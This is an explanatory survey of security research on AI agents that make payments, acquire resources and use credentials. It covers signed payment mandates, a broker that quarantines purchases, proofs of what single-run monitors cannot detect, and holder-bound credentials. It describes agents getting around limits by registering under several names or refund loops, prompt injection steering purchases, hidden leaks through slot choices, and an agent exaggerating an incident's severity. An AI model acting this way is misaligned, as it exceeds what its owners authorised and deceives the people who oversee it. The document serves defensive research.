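An agent that spends $30 of its budget on a hosting account keeps the account and an access token for putting code online, unlike a household that buys groceries with food benefits and eats them. The company behind the agent therefore has to check both whether the payment was right and what the purchase now allows the agent to do. Payment systems for agents already check payments quite thoroughly, but the most detailed proposal for checking what a purchase allows dates only from September.

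### What a signed payment proves

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, has since taken over its standardisation. Online payment systems are normally designed for a person to click "buy" on a trusted website. AP2 replaces the click with *mandates*, digitally signed records of what the user authorised. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may place a particular order, and a Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the money that the agent may pay for it.

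If the user is present, they see the finished order and approve it on a screen that no language model controls. Users who will be away sign *open* mandates, which set conditions for a later purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. When the agent finds a suitable order, it signs *closed* mandates for that order with its own key.

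Suppose the travel company's owner signs open mandates for one hosting plan, costing at most $30, from any of three providers. The mandates name the agent's key, so a thief who copies them cannot use them without stealing that key too. The agent picks a $25 plan, and the hosting provider signs a record of the plan and its price. Both closed mandates include a hash of this record, a short code that would change if anyone altered the record. The hosting provider checks that the hash matches and that the plan meets the owner's conditions. A separate company that holds the owner's card details checks the payment conditions before it releases a payment credential for the order. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code to do all these checks, even when a language model conducts the conversation.

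If every check passes, the hosting provider has good evidence that the owner set these conditions, that her agent chose this order, and that the order meets the conditions. A limit on repeated purchases takes more work to check because, according to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, whoever checks it has to keep track of earlier payments under the same open mandate. AP2 also forbids agents from approving several different orders with one open mandate. But the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the other companies cannot rely on the agent to obey this rule.

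*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) points out that mandates protect a transaction only once someone has signed it. They don't protect the catalogue entries, tool results and messages that led the agent to its choice. A hosting provider could plant text in its catalogue that steers the agent to a $29 plan when a $5 plan would do, and every signature would still be valid. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 to examine, so they built their own. They listed 48 threats and demonstrated attacks that covered all eight they rated as high risk. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes the same gap in AP2's first version. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) reports 14 weaknesses in the current version and its sample code, none of which a better language model would fix.

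### Two tests of agents that pay

Agents often buy data in very small amounts. *Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) describes a common standard for these purchases. A website answers a request with a price, and the agent pays in a digital currency tied to the dollar before it gets the data.

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on 80 tasks that involved buying data this way from simulated sellers. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 tasks and made no payment or budget errors. The models differed most on the 26 tasks designed around dishonest sellers, where GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 and GPT-6 Luna passed two. When a seller demanded a second payment for data a model had already bought, the model paid in 52 of 108 cases.

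In one such task, Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid a seller another $0.001 for a document it already had. It spent $0.013 and failed. Claude Opus 5.5 refused the charge, bought the document from a different seller for $0.010, spent $0.022 in total and passed. Both stayed within the $0.024 budget. A client who cared only about total spending would prefer Sonnet's choice, so the grading reflects a view that agents should not give in to false charges. Each model tried each task only once, and the researchers ran the models through a gateway that their company operates.

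Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, tested software that looks for fraud in agents' payments. It did no better than chance on eight of twenty kinds of fraud. It flagged only 3 percent of cases in which a genuine seller charged 15 to 70 percent too much, because legitimate prices often change by similar amounts. A signed checkout record like AP2's would help detect such overcharges, since it fixes a price to compare with the charge.

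A company could have people review the payments, but this costs far too much when the payments are small. The median payment in Srivastava and Paul's data was $0.007, and they assume that a review costs $1.00. An agent with a $50 limit could make about 7,143 payments of that size, and reviewing them all would cost $7,143, or $714 at ten cents per review. The software flagged 6.5 percent of honest sessions. Reviewing only that share of the payments, at $1.00 each, would still cost about $464, more than nine times the agent's budget.

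This problem disappears for larger purchases. If the agent spent the same $50 on ten items at $5 each, reviewing them all at $1 each would cost $10. A $1 review adds only 5 percent to the price of a $20 computer rental, so a company can afford to have someone review each purchase of an account or a machine. But a reviewer who sees only the order and the receipt may still miss something important.

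### A correct purchase with the wrong result

In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) study the difference between paying for a resource and having permission to use it. In their main example, an agent is allowed to spend $20 on one rented computer that can only read data and has no outside connections. The agent orders the right product, pays the right price and receives a valid receipt, but the computer comes with an administrator credential and can reach external networks. This can happen without anyone cheating, because a cloud provider can deliver exactly the product ordered and still attach a default identity with far more rights than the task needs.

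In the next example, the agent gets around a limit without spending any money. Each task is allowed only one active worker, a helper that the agent sets up to do part of the job. The agent registers under four names with a service that gives each new user a free worker, and ends up with four workers.

In the last example, a task may hold only one active credential, but the provider refunds credentials without cancelling them. If each costs $20, an agent that buys one, gets a refund and buys another has spent $20 overall and holds two working credentials. After ten purchases and nine refunds, it would hold ten, still for $20.

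| Purchase | Net spending | What the task allows | What the agent has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented computer | $20 | Read-only access, no outside connections | Administrator rights and outside connections |
| Free workers | $0 | One worker | Four workers |
| Refunded credential | $20 | One active credential | Two active credentials |

A $20 spending cap would allow all three. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of payments between agents, lists "misuse under valid authorization" among the field's open problems. The formula for general value does not help either, because a free worker has a face value of zero.

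Zhu and Wang prove that inspecting the payment more closely would not solve the problem. Suppose two purchases produce identical records, with the same buyer, price, mandate and receipt, but one delivers a read-only computer and the other a computer with administrator rights. A program that checks only the records must give the same answer for both, so it either lets in the administrator credential or rejects the acceptable read-only computer. To avoid both errors, it needs evidence about the delivered resource or a guarantee from the provider about the most the resource could do.

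### From proposal to activation

Zhu and Wang propose placing a program called a broker between the agent and anyone who supplies it with resources. Each purchase, registration or other acquisition would go through six stages.

| Stage | What the broker does | In the $20 example |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Checks the plan against the task's limits | Accepts an order for one isolated, read-only computer |
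| Reserve | Sets aside the money or credit | Takes $20 out of the available budget |
| Dispatch | Records the order, then sends it | Orders the computer under a unique reference |
| Quarantine | Locks away whatever comes back | Keeps the computer and its credential from the agent |
| Resolve | Finds out what the resource can do | Discovers the administrator rights and outside connections |
| Activate | Decides whether the agent may use it | Refuses, so the computer stays in quarantine |

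During quarantine, the agent cannot use the resource. The broker keeps passwords and keys in a vault. It has the provider create rented computers switched off or disconnected from the network, because a machine that starts immediately could do damage before anyone has examined it. If the resource is another agent, the broker withholds its address so that nobody can give it work.

A part of the system called the resolver then queries the provider for the resource's configuration. It does not use the product description, because even the $20 computer's description was correct. It looks up the resource's identity and roles, the networks and data it can reach, whether its holder can copy or pass on its credential, and whether it can create further agents. If the provider does not report one of these, the resolver assumes the worst case, for example that a computer can reach the internet. If there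 is no safe worst case to assume, the resource stays in quarantine.

Activation requires a new decision because approval to buy something doesn't include permission to use it. The broker runs the same checks when it prepares an activation and again just before recording it. If a task is allowed one active worker and requests to activate two arrive at the same moment, both can pass the first check because neither worker is active yet. The broker's database records one activation at a time, so after it records one, the broker rejects the other because the task has reached its limit.

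Even after activation, the agent receives only a *handle*, never the actual credential. The handle is a reference that works only through the broker, much like the forwarding program that Redell described in 1974. For each protected action, the broker issues a single-use permit that names the target, the recipient and the purpose, then checks it again when the agent acts. If the travel company withdraws a permission in between, the action fails.

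### A rule for everything the agent holds

At activation, the broker considers the new resource together with everything the agent already has. The company might allow at most one active worker, forbid credentials that the agent can pass on, or bar the agent from holding a credential for reading sensitive data and one for publishing at the same time. Zhu and Wang call the full set of these limits an *envelope*.

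The limits apply to the party that controls the resources, whatever names it uses. In the example with four free workers, the broker activates one and leaves the other three in quarantine. A second grant under the same policy does not start a new count. A refund puts money back in the budget, but the old credential still counts toward the limit until there is proof, other than the agent's claim to have deleted it, that nobody can use it.

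Every envelope must be *downward closed*, meaning that an acceptable set of resources remains acceptable if the agent loses some of them or they become less powerful. An agent therefore never breaches its envelope because a credential expires. An envelope also cannot require the agent to hold anything, such as a backup server. Zhu and Wang check such requirements separately.

Spending limits cannot replace the envelope. Stantchev's software for x402 payments, for example, limits the size of each payment, the total for each day and the total for each website. An agent could use any number of free workers without exceeding any of these limits.

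The company could try to fix this by giving each resource a price in points. If a worker costs one point and the limit is one, the agent can have only one worker. But points cannot express every limit on combinations. Suppose the company allows two reading credentials or two publishing credentials, but never one of each. Let a reading credential cost *r* points and a publishing credential *p* points, with a limit of *L*. Both of the allowed pairs have to fit, so

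2*r* ≤ *L* and 2*p* ≤ *L*.

Adding the two inequalities and dividing by two gives *r* + *p* ≤ *L*, so the forbidden pair also fits. More totals with different point values would not help, because each would allow the forbidden pair for the same reason. The company has to state the forbidden combination directly.

A list of allowed items also fails, because each credential is approved separately. If the list includes credentials for both reading and publishing, an agent can acquire both.

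### What the proofs and tests cover

Zhu and Wang proved eight properties of their design. Paying for, receiving and inspecting a resource does not make it usable until it is activated. Every usable resource traces back to one current grant from the company, and the active resources together always stay within the envelope. The agent cannot get around the envelope by splitting an order, using new names or spreading purchases among its helpers. Repeating an order after a system crash cannot activate the same delivery twice.

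The other properties concern what happens later. A refund does not make room for another resource. When the company changes its policy or withdraws a grant, old permits and handles stop working. The broker must accept a protected action only if the resource allowed it under the limits in force at that moment.

These results depend on eleven assumptions. The most demanding is *complete mediation*, meaning every acquisition and every protected action goes through the broker. The resolver must never underestimate what a resource can do. The system must recognise when several names belong to the same party, and after a lost connection, providers must be able to confirm whether an order went through. Checking a permit and taking the action it allows must happen as one step. The design covers only a fixed list of resource types and ways to obtain them, because no general method can decide whether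 a right will leak in an arbitrary system.

The researchers tested a version of the design on five kinds of resource: paid services, API allowances, computers, credentials and new agents. For each kind, they wrote four harmless sequences of events and eight unsafe ones, which included the three examples above. The system accepted all 20 harmless sequences and stopped all 40 unsafe ones. It stopped 25 at activation, 5 at delivery and 10 at use. A separately written program that checked the records reached the same result in every case and detected all 89 records that the researchers had altered.

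For comparison, Zhu and Wang ran six simpler checks on the same sequences, including one that looked only at the amount and one that looked only at the mandate. All six accepted every unsafe sequence. Zhu and Wang chose the sequences to produce this result, so it shows what such checks cannot detect but does not measure how often they fail in practice.

They also used parts of two real coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, to send orders to a local test service. They forwarded 18 of these orders to a version of the broker that controlled containers, which are isolated environments for running programs. The 2 harmless orders ran to completion, and none of the 16 unsafe ones started a container without authorisation. No language model chose the orders, and no cloud provider took part, so the tests do not show how the system would handle an agent that tries to get around it.

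The checks took about two milliseconds for a typical sequence, not counting storage, network delays or the provider's own work. That is fast enough to check purchases far too small to justify human review. The greater burden is writing and maintaining a resolver for each provider.

Zhu and Wang also looked for the information that a broker would need in 32 pieces of public documentation, from AP2, three other standards for agents and a test of AI self-replication. They listed 39 items, such as what a resource can do and who controls it. In 1,230 of the 1,248 combinations of document and item, the document lacked the item. Many gaps are to be expected because most of these documents serve other purposes, but even all the documents relevant to one kind of resource did not together supply everything on the list. When the researchers submitted a complete and valid set of AP2 records, the broker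 correctly kept the resource inactive because the records contained no evidence of what the provider had delivered. The company could add a custom condition about access to an AP2 mandate, and the broker could use it, but the broker would still need evidence that the delivered resource complied.

### Whether the assumptions are realistic

Complete mediation is realistic for an agent that can act only through a short list of tools, but much harder for a programming agent, which commonly needs a command line and network access. Zhu and Wang exclude general command lines, direct network access and unregistered tool servers from their guarantee. An agent with an ordinary web browser could register for a free service, read the new key on the screen and start using it, and the broker would have no record of the key.

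The travel company could prevent this by blocking all outside connections except those through the broker, and by supporting only two hosting companies. The ferry agent could still do its job, but it could not sign up with a small data supplier missing from the broker until someone wrote a resolver for that supplier or approved the purchase by hand. That work may be worthwhile for a $20 account that the agent will use for a year, but not for a $0.007 file. However, a file usually gives the agent no new access and does not need to go through activation.

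Complete mediation also makes it easier to identify who is using several names. Sellers of AI accounts get past providers' identity checks because each provider sees only the names and documents a customer submits. The travel company's broker can see that all four registrations for free workers come from the company's own agent. It loses this advantage if the agent persuades someone outside the company to register a worker on its behalf.

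The broker can verify that a description came from the provider, but not that it is true or complete. Zhu and Wang allow for providers delivering something stronger than the agent ordered, but assume that they report its configuration truthfully. This assumption is fairly safe for a large cloud company, whose own access controls depend on the same records. A small seller may have no such records, and a dishonest one could describe a worker as isolated while copying everything it processes. The proofs do not cover hidden behaviour of this kind.

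Many services would also have to change, or the company would have to put a gateway in front of them, because ordinary APIs do not support single-use permits. If the broker checks a permit and then sends a normal request, the company might withdraw its permission in between. A delay of a few milliseconds hardly matters for a search, but it might for a large bank transfer, and the proofs do not cover a system with such a delay.

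The design refuses requests whenever information is missing, which can block useful work. Suppose the ferry agent may hold only one hosting credential and is trying to change providers. If the old provider cannot confirm that its credential no longer works, the old credential still counts towards the limit, and the agent cannot activate a new one. A person would have to raise the limit or find another way to permanently disable the old credential. Companies that often face such delays may set loose limits from the start, which would make the guarantee less useful.

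The broker also cannot tell for whom the agent is working, so the agent can still use its handle to run a stranger's searches.

### Passing a role in the cloud

Large cloud providers already have a narrower version of the activation check. On Amazon's AWS, a rented computer can have a role, which is an identity with its own permissions. Zhu and Wang note that AWS requires one permission to start a computer and another to give it a particular role. Google Cloud similarly requires permission to act as an identity before someone can attach it to a resource. Without these rules, anyone who could start a computer could give it an administrator's role and use that role through the computer.

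These checks would block the order in the $20 example if the extra rights came from a role the agent was not allowed to pass. They have two advantages over a broker. The provider refuses the order before the computer exists, so nobody has to quarantine anything. The provider also enforces the rule whichever program sends the order, so an agent cannot avoid the check by using a command line.

The protection depends on how the customer sets it up. If the agent uses the owner's login, it may be able to pass any role that the owner can. The check also happens when someone attaches the role, so if an administrator later adds rights to an approved role, every computer that already has the role gains those rights without a new check. Under Zhu and Wang's design, such a change would make the old handles stop working until the resolver had examined the computers again.

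Role checks do not help with refunds, or with workers that need no special role. A cloud provider can limit the number of computers in one account, but four accounts under different names would each get their own limit. Zhu and Wang therefore treat the provider's decision as one piece of evidence and keep their own record of everything the agent holds.

That record is most useful when an agent deals with several providers. Suppose the ferry agent has an approved AWS role for reading customer records and then opens a free account with a publishing service. Neither provider has a record of what the other granted. Only the travel company could discover that its agent has both the role and the account, and only if it had kept track of each.

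## Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

A company that records everything its agent holds can limit the total, even when each acquisition looks acceptable. It also needs to track the agent's actions together, because a series of permitted actions can break a rule that none of them breaks alone. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) calls this a compositional authorisation failure. A monitor that remembers earlier steps can catch most kinds. But the paper proves that if a monitor examines one run at a time (everything an agent does from receiving a task to finishing it), there is one kind it cannot catch without also raising false alarms.

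### A limit on the total

Suppose a consultant allows her assistant to tell a client about a few free hours but does not want the client to see her whole week. The client asks about Monday, then Tuesday, and so on through Friday. Each answer passes a check of that message alone because it reveals only one day, but after five answers the client has the whole week.

Pandey and colleagues tested an agent running on the model Qwen3-30B on a calendar task with this kind of limit, in 60 runs under each of three conditions. With no guard, the agent disclosed more in total than the user had agreed to in 22 of 60 runs, although every action passed its own check. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, the agent exceeded the limit in 20 runs, a difference that could easily be chance. With a guard that kept a running total and refused any action that would exceed the limit,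 it never did. This guard also blocked nothing in 120 control runs where the agent stayed within the limit.

The last guard unsurprisingly succeeded, since it checked exactly the rule that the agent was breaking. The purpose check's failure is more informative, because a company might expect stricter checks on each action to help. How often agents fail also depends on the model. A second agent, running on Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

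### Two runs that differ only in a secret

A user asks a scheduling assistant to find a time for a team meeting, and lets it share when she is free but not why she is busy. An assistant can break a rule like this openly. In *Capable but Careless* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 included someone else's fertility appointment in a Saturday schedule meant for planning a car journey, a leak that anyone reading the message could see. Pandey and colleagues describe a violation that is harder to see, because the assistant's messages look harmless.

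| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Free slots | 10 and 11 | 10 and 11 |
| Reason another slot is busy | Ordinary meeting | Confidential interview |
| Steps taken | Read calendar, work out free slots, propose one | The same |
| Slot offered | 10 | 11 |

Neither run breaks a rule, because both slots are free each time, the assistant may offer either one, and it never mentions a reason. But if the assistant always behaves the same way in the same situation, its offer can only have changed because the reason for the busy slot changed. A colleague who knows this pattern and is offered slot 11 can conclude that the user is holding an interview.

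A choice between two slots reveals at most one bit of information, but that is enough to show whether someone is holding a confidential interview.

### The purpose condition

Pandey and colleagues express the user's rule as a condition on every pair of runs, *t* and *t*′, that the agent can produce:

if low(*t*) = low(*t*′) and D(hi(*t*)) = D(hi(*t*′)), then α(obs(*t*)) = α(obs(*t*′)).

- **low** is the declared purpose and any other input that needs no protection.
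- **hi** is the sensitive context that the agent can read, here the full calendar.
- **D** picks out the part of that context which may influence the disclosure, here whether each slot is free.
- **obs** is what the agent discloses.
- **α** picks out the parts of the disclosure that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered and any reason given.

The condition requires two runs with the same ordinary inputs and the same authorised information to disclose the same thing. The two runs in the table violate it because they have the same purpose and free slots but different offers.

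Someone has to choose D and α, and a poor choice changes what counts as a leak. If α included the exact wording, for example, a friendlier greeting in one run would violate the condition.

The condition is a version of *noninterference*, an older security rule that secret inputs must not affect what outsiders observe. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) explain in *Hyperproperties* that such a rule applies to a system's whole set of possible runs, because whether one run is acceptable depends on what the system would have done in another.

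### Why a single run cannot reveal the leak

The impossibility proof is short:

1. Take any run by itself. The condition compares pairs of runs, and the only pair available is that run with itself.
2. A run has the same inputs and the same disclosure as itself, so it satisfies the condition.
3. Every run is therefore compliant when taken alone, and a monitor that flags one raises a false alarm.
4. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can therefore flag nothing, including either run in the table.

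An alarm on the second run counts as false, even though the run came from an assistant that leaks, because an assistant that doesn't leak could produce the same run. It might offer slot 11 every time, whatever the calendar contains, and so reveal nothing about the interview. A monitor that sees only this run cannot tell the two assistants apart, however capable its model is. A written record of the assistant's reasoning might mention avoiding the interview, which would be strong evidence of a leak but not proof, because the assistant might have offered slot 11 anyway.

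The leak is possible only because the assistant can choose which free slot to offer. If the user tells it always to offer the earliest one, offering slot 11 while slot 10 is free breaks her instruction within a single run, and an ordinary monitor can catch it. Pandey and colleagues prove that single-run monitoring is enough whenever the other rules leave no such choice. But the assistant would then be less useful, because it could not offer a later slot when a colleague has a train to catch.

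### Accepting false alarms

A monitor could prevent the leak by blocking every message once the assistant has read the reasons in the calendar, but it would also block messages from honest assistants. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced a guardrail called Fides, rejects full noninterference as too restrictive for this reason. Fides instead labels sensitive data and tracks it through the run. It can keep the word "interview" out of outgoing messages, but it does not prevent the interview from influencing which slot the assistant offers.

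Less drastic monitors face a limit that Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, states as a formula. Score a monitor by averaging the share of leaking runs it blocks and the share of clean runs it allows. For any monitor that sees one run,

score ≤ ½ + ½ × TV.

Total variation distance (TV) measures how differently clean and leaking systems behave in monitored runs. It is 0 if each outcome occurs equally often in both systems and 1 if no outcome occurs in both.

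For example, suppose an honest assistant chooses between slots 10 and 11 by tossing a coin. A leaking assistant offers slot 11 when there is an interview, which happens one week in five, and slot 10 otherwise. The honest assistant offers slot 10 half of the time and the leaking one 80 percent of the time, so TV is 0.3. A monitor that sees only the offer can therefore score at most 65 percent, and to do so it must block every offer of slot 10, including half of the honest assistant's messages. If interviews happened in half of all weeks, both assistants would offer each slot equally often, and the monitor could do no better than guess.

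### Comparing runs

An auditor can copy the calendar, replace the interview with an ordinary meeting, and run the assistant again on the copy. If the assistant is deterministic and starts from the same state, a different offer proves that the reason mattered. *MELON* (2025) describes a guard that makes a similar comparison to detect prompt injection, checking an agent's tool calls against those from a second run under a task-neutral prompt.

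Each comparison requires at least one extra run, and the auditor has to keep that run from sending real messages or spending real money. Waiting for suitable pairs to occur naturally would take a long time, because two weeks rarely have the same free slots. It would also take more and more computation, since a monitor has to compare each new run with a growing store of old ones, as *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) points out.

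Most agents involve randomness, because language models usually choose their words partly by chance. The assistant may offer different slots from the same calendar, so a single difference doesn't prove that the reason influenced the offer. The auditor has to run both versions many times and compare how often each slot appears. If the assistant offers slot 11 in 60 of 100 runs with the interview and 50 of 100 without it, the reason may have influenced the choice, but a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if it hadn't.

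More runs make the evidence stronger but never conclusive, because an assistant with no bias and one with a very small bias can produce the same results. Xu shows that the number of runs needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so detecting a difference of one percentage point takes about a hundred times as many runs as detecting one of ten points.

*CascadeLedger* (2026) reduces this problem by replaying a system with the same random seed and remaining budget while changing one hidden field at a time. This requires control over the system, which an outsider usually lacks. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) covers experiments by outsiders who want to know how a website uses their data. They cannot reset the website, so two visits may start from different states. The paper recommends assigning treatments at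 random to many test units and calculating how likely chance alone is to produce the observed difference. The same method would suit an auditor testing another company's agent, especially if the agent remembers earlier conversations.

The auditor also has to decide which parts of the output to compare. Xu tested monitors on a service that might leak one customer's data to another. When the monitors compared only the field the customer had asked for, they detected 1.4 percent of leaks in the rest of the response. When they compared the whole response, they detected 90.4 percent of those leaks but also flagged 75.7 percent of clean responses.

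### Guardrails, model judges and an audit

Pandey and colleagues surveyed six guardrails and found that none compares runs made for the same purpose. They read each published design, without running the software, and worked out which of eight classes of failure a monitor with that information could detect. Asking a person to approve each tool call covered none, Task Shield covered one, RTBAS three, CaMeL five, and Fides and SAFEFLOW seven each. All six missed the class that includes the scheduling leak.

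These are limits of the designs, not measured detection rates. The zero for human approval also seems too low, since a person reading a request might notice that an email is going to the wrong recipient.

The researchers then asked nine language models to judge the scheduling runs one action at a time, using ten versions of the scenario three times each. Eight models never blocked any action. Kimi-K2.6 blocked 3 of 180 actions, compared with 1 of 180 in a harmless control, so its blocks probably reflected general caution. Each model blocked an openly improper action, forwarding information to an outsider, in all 30 trials. When the researchers showed them both scheduling runs together, eight models detected the leak all 30 times and Llama-4-Maverick detected it 17 times.

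The comparison shows that the models could recognise the leak but needed the second run to do so. It does not show how reliable they would be as auditors, because no matching test used harmless pairs of runs. An assistant that chose slots by coin toss would often make two different offers without leaking anything, so a judge that flagged every difference would raise many false alarms.

The researchers found no leak of this kind in 80 scheduling trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, in which they kept the free slots the same and varied only the hidden reason. An early analysis had reported a statistically significant signal because the software was counting a word that happened to vary. The raw outputs showed that the model had offered the same slots under both conditions.

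The model also passed all ten trials with a planted instruction to forward information and all ten with a narrow limit on sharing. Zero failures is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 percent for each set of ten trials, and up to 3.7 percent for the 80 scheduling trials. These results may not apply to later models.

Other agents do reveal secrets through their actions. In *Indistinguishable Agents* (2026), He, Hou and colleagues gave a shopping agent running on Qwen3-8B pairs of tasks that differed only in private facts about the customer. Another model, shown only what the merchant could see, identified the correct version 78 percent of the time. It was right more than 60 percent of the time even when a judge had found no disclosure, often because the agent had replaced a private fact with a vague phrase such as "going through a personal transition". A stricter judge might catch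 some of these phrases within one run, so this is weaker evidence for the kind of leak in the scheduling example.

He and colleagues then trained the agent to complete its task while making the two versions hard to tell apart. On tasks that required it to talk to the store's own assistant, the observer's accuracy fell from about 90 to 52 percent, close to guessing, and the agent completed more tasks than before. Training makes leaks rarer but doesn't guarantee that none occur. If the scheduling assistant receives only a list of free and busy slots, the reasons cannot influence its offer.

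### Where a monitor with memory is enough

The impossibility proof concerns disclosures that depend on information the purpose does not authorise. Many conversions of money or access are easier to catch, because the evidence is in a single run. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a rule against writing to the network after reading a file. A monitor can enforce it by recording only that the file was read. A similar rule would stop an agent from reading a customer list and then sending it to an outsider. A monitor can also catch a split purchase by keeping a running total, and enforce a rule against holding two particular permissions at once by keeping a list of current permissions.

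*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes two banking runs with the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In one run, the agent pays a supplier listed in the transaction history, while in the other it pays an account number that appears only in an attacker's email. The payment call alone looks normal in both runs, but the history distinguishes them.

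On recorded runs, a rule that flagged every unapproved transfer caught 79 percent of successful attacks but also flagged 44 percent of harmless runs. Flagging only transfers to unfamiliar payees lowered these figures to 70 and 24 percent. An attacker could defeat this second rule in 94 percent of the flagged runs by planting one line that looked like an account record. When the monitor accepted only answers to lookups the agent had made, the planted line no longer worked, and detection did not fall.

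*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea while an agent is working. A separate model reads the user's request and writes a policy for that task before the agent sees any outside text. For a refund, the policy might require the agent to read the transaction history first, then pay only a sender and amount listed there. The researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and asked whether any permitted sequence of calls would achieve the attacker's goal. Sapien ruled out 93 to 95 percent of attacks on a set of short tasks, compared with 83 to 87 percent for a simple list of allowed tools. On a set of longer tasks, Sapien ruled out 65 percent and the list 32 percent. With Sapien, the agent completed one to five fewer of the 97 short tasks than it did with no policy. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that a hijacked agent could still leak information through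 the order of its permitted calls. This is the same kind of channel as the choice between two slots.

A monitor with memory can also fail because it lacks evidence. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, studied pairs of agents that each had to resolve a security incident and competed for a shared slot. Two guards blocked every attempt to interfere with the other agent's incident, and avoidable missed deadlines fell from more than a third of episodes to at most 1 in 40. But an agent could still take the slot by exaggerating the severity of its own incident, and neither guard detected this. Unlike the scheduling leak, the exaggeration could have been caught within one run by a monitor with an independent record of the correct severity.

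Displacement is closer to the scheduling leak, because it too can be detected only by comparison. The holder's spending has to be compared with what it would have been without the grant.

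## Permissions tied to a purpose and a holder

Besides monitoring how an agent uses a permission, a company can build limits into the permission itself, so that a forbidden use fails when the agent attempts it. *Purpose binding* attaches the permitted use to a permission and checks every use against it. *Holder binding* makes a credential work only for a party that can prove it is the intended holder. Most of the components are older than AI agents, and three research designs published between September and November 2026 combine them for agents that call tools. In tests, these designs stop most attacks by outsiders on an honest user's agent. They do much less to stop a user who wants to convert the permission into general capability.

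### Credentials that can only be narrowed

*Attenuation* means narrowing a permission when delegating it, so that the receiver never gets more than the giver had. An ordinary API key does not allow this, because its holder can share only the whole key. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential that any holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it.

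A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions and a signature. The service creates the first signature from the identifier and a secret key, using a function F that nobody can practically reverse. To add a restriction, the holder applies F again, using the current signature as the key:

signature 1 = F(secret key, identifier)
signature 2 = F(signature 1, "blocks 100 to 500 only")
signature 3 = F(signature 2, "read only")

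The holder passes on the list with only the last signature. To remove "read only", the recipient would need signature 2, which nobody can work out from signature 3. The service has the secret key, so it can recalculate the signatures and detect any change to the list.

In a longer example from the paper, a storage service gives a macaroon to a web forum, which passes a narrower one to a user.

| Restriction | Set by the storage service | Added by the forum |
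|---|---|---|
| Blocks of data | 100 to 500 | 235 |
| Operations | Read and write | – |
| Expiry | 8 May 2013, 3 pm | 1 May 2013, 1 am |
| Network address | – | One address only |

The user's requests must satisfy both columns. If the forum had instead added "blocks 1 to 1,000", the user would have gained nothing, because the service would still enforce its own limit of 100 to 500.

A restriction on a macaroon can also require fresh proof from a third party, for example that the user belongs to a certain group. But a macaroon is still a bearer credential, so a thief who meets its conditions can use a copy. Resellers might even find macaroons convenient, since they could give each customer a copy that expires after a month, and the service wouldn't know.

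### Proving who holds it

Two internet standards tie an access token to a cryptographic key. The agent's software keeps a private key, and the access token identifies the matching public key. Under DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the software signs a short statement for each request, and the service checks the signature. Under mutual TLS, the software proves it has the private key when it opens an encrypted connection.

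*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) points out that connection-level proof is lost when an intermediary, such as a company's gateway, ends one connection and starts another. Signatures on individual requests survive this, but the service must stop anyone from resending a copied request. The paper also says that the language model must never have access to credentials, so that hidden instructions cannot make it reveal them.

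Holder binding makes a stolen access token useless without the holder's key. Dantuluri and Sundi attacked their own system with 200,000 forged or altered access tokens, and it accepted none. It accepted a stolen token when the attacker could also present the victim's identity, so the key needs as much protection as a password. A holder who wants to sell a token can also hand over the key, unless the key is stored in hardware that prevents copying.

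### Lifetimes, budgets and revocation

Kasselman and colleagues recommend short credential lifetimes partly because they reduce the need for cancellation. A service that checks a credential's signature without contacting the issuer cannot detect that the credential has been cancelled. If credentials last five minutes, an agent that makes 100 calls a minute could make up to 500 more after a cancellation. Checking with the issuer before every call would prevent this, but then no call could go through while the issuer was offline.

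A call budget limits how many times a credential can be used. Suppose the ferry agent needs about 40 searches for a task and its credential allows 50. An outsider who tricks the agent into searching for him can get only about ten searches before the agent has too few left for its task.

When a company cancels a permission, it also needs to cancel every narrower permission derived from it. With macaroons, a type of credential, the issuing service can make the original valid only with recent proof from a revocation service that it hasn't been cancelled. Every narrower copy inherits this requirement, so cancelling the original also cancels the copies.

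| Control | Conversion it blocks | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Attenuation | Use of a helper's excess permissions for the wrong party | Misuse within the sub-task |
| Holder binding | Sale or theft of a copied credential | Relaying requests for a stranger |
| Short lifetime | Prolonged use of a stolen credential | Renewal by the account holder |
| Call budget | Repackaging one permission for many users | A few extra calls per task |
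| Revocation of all descendants | Use by helpers after the task ends | Misuse before the cancellation |

These controls do not cover purchases that bring new access, which need something like the quarantine described earlier. They also do not affect displacement, because in that case the holder uses the permission as intended.

### One grant and two agents

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these controls in a program that checks every action that moves data. A trusted component outside the language model turns the user's request into a root grant. The grant specifies its holder and purpose, the kinds of data it covers, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many more times the holder and its helpers may delegate it.

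In the main example, a user asks an orchestrator to summarise a confidential contract, and the orchestrator delegates the formatting to a second agent. The delegation depths in this table are illustrative.

| Part of the grant | Orchestrator | Formatter |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Summarise the contract | Format the summary |
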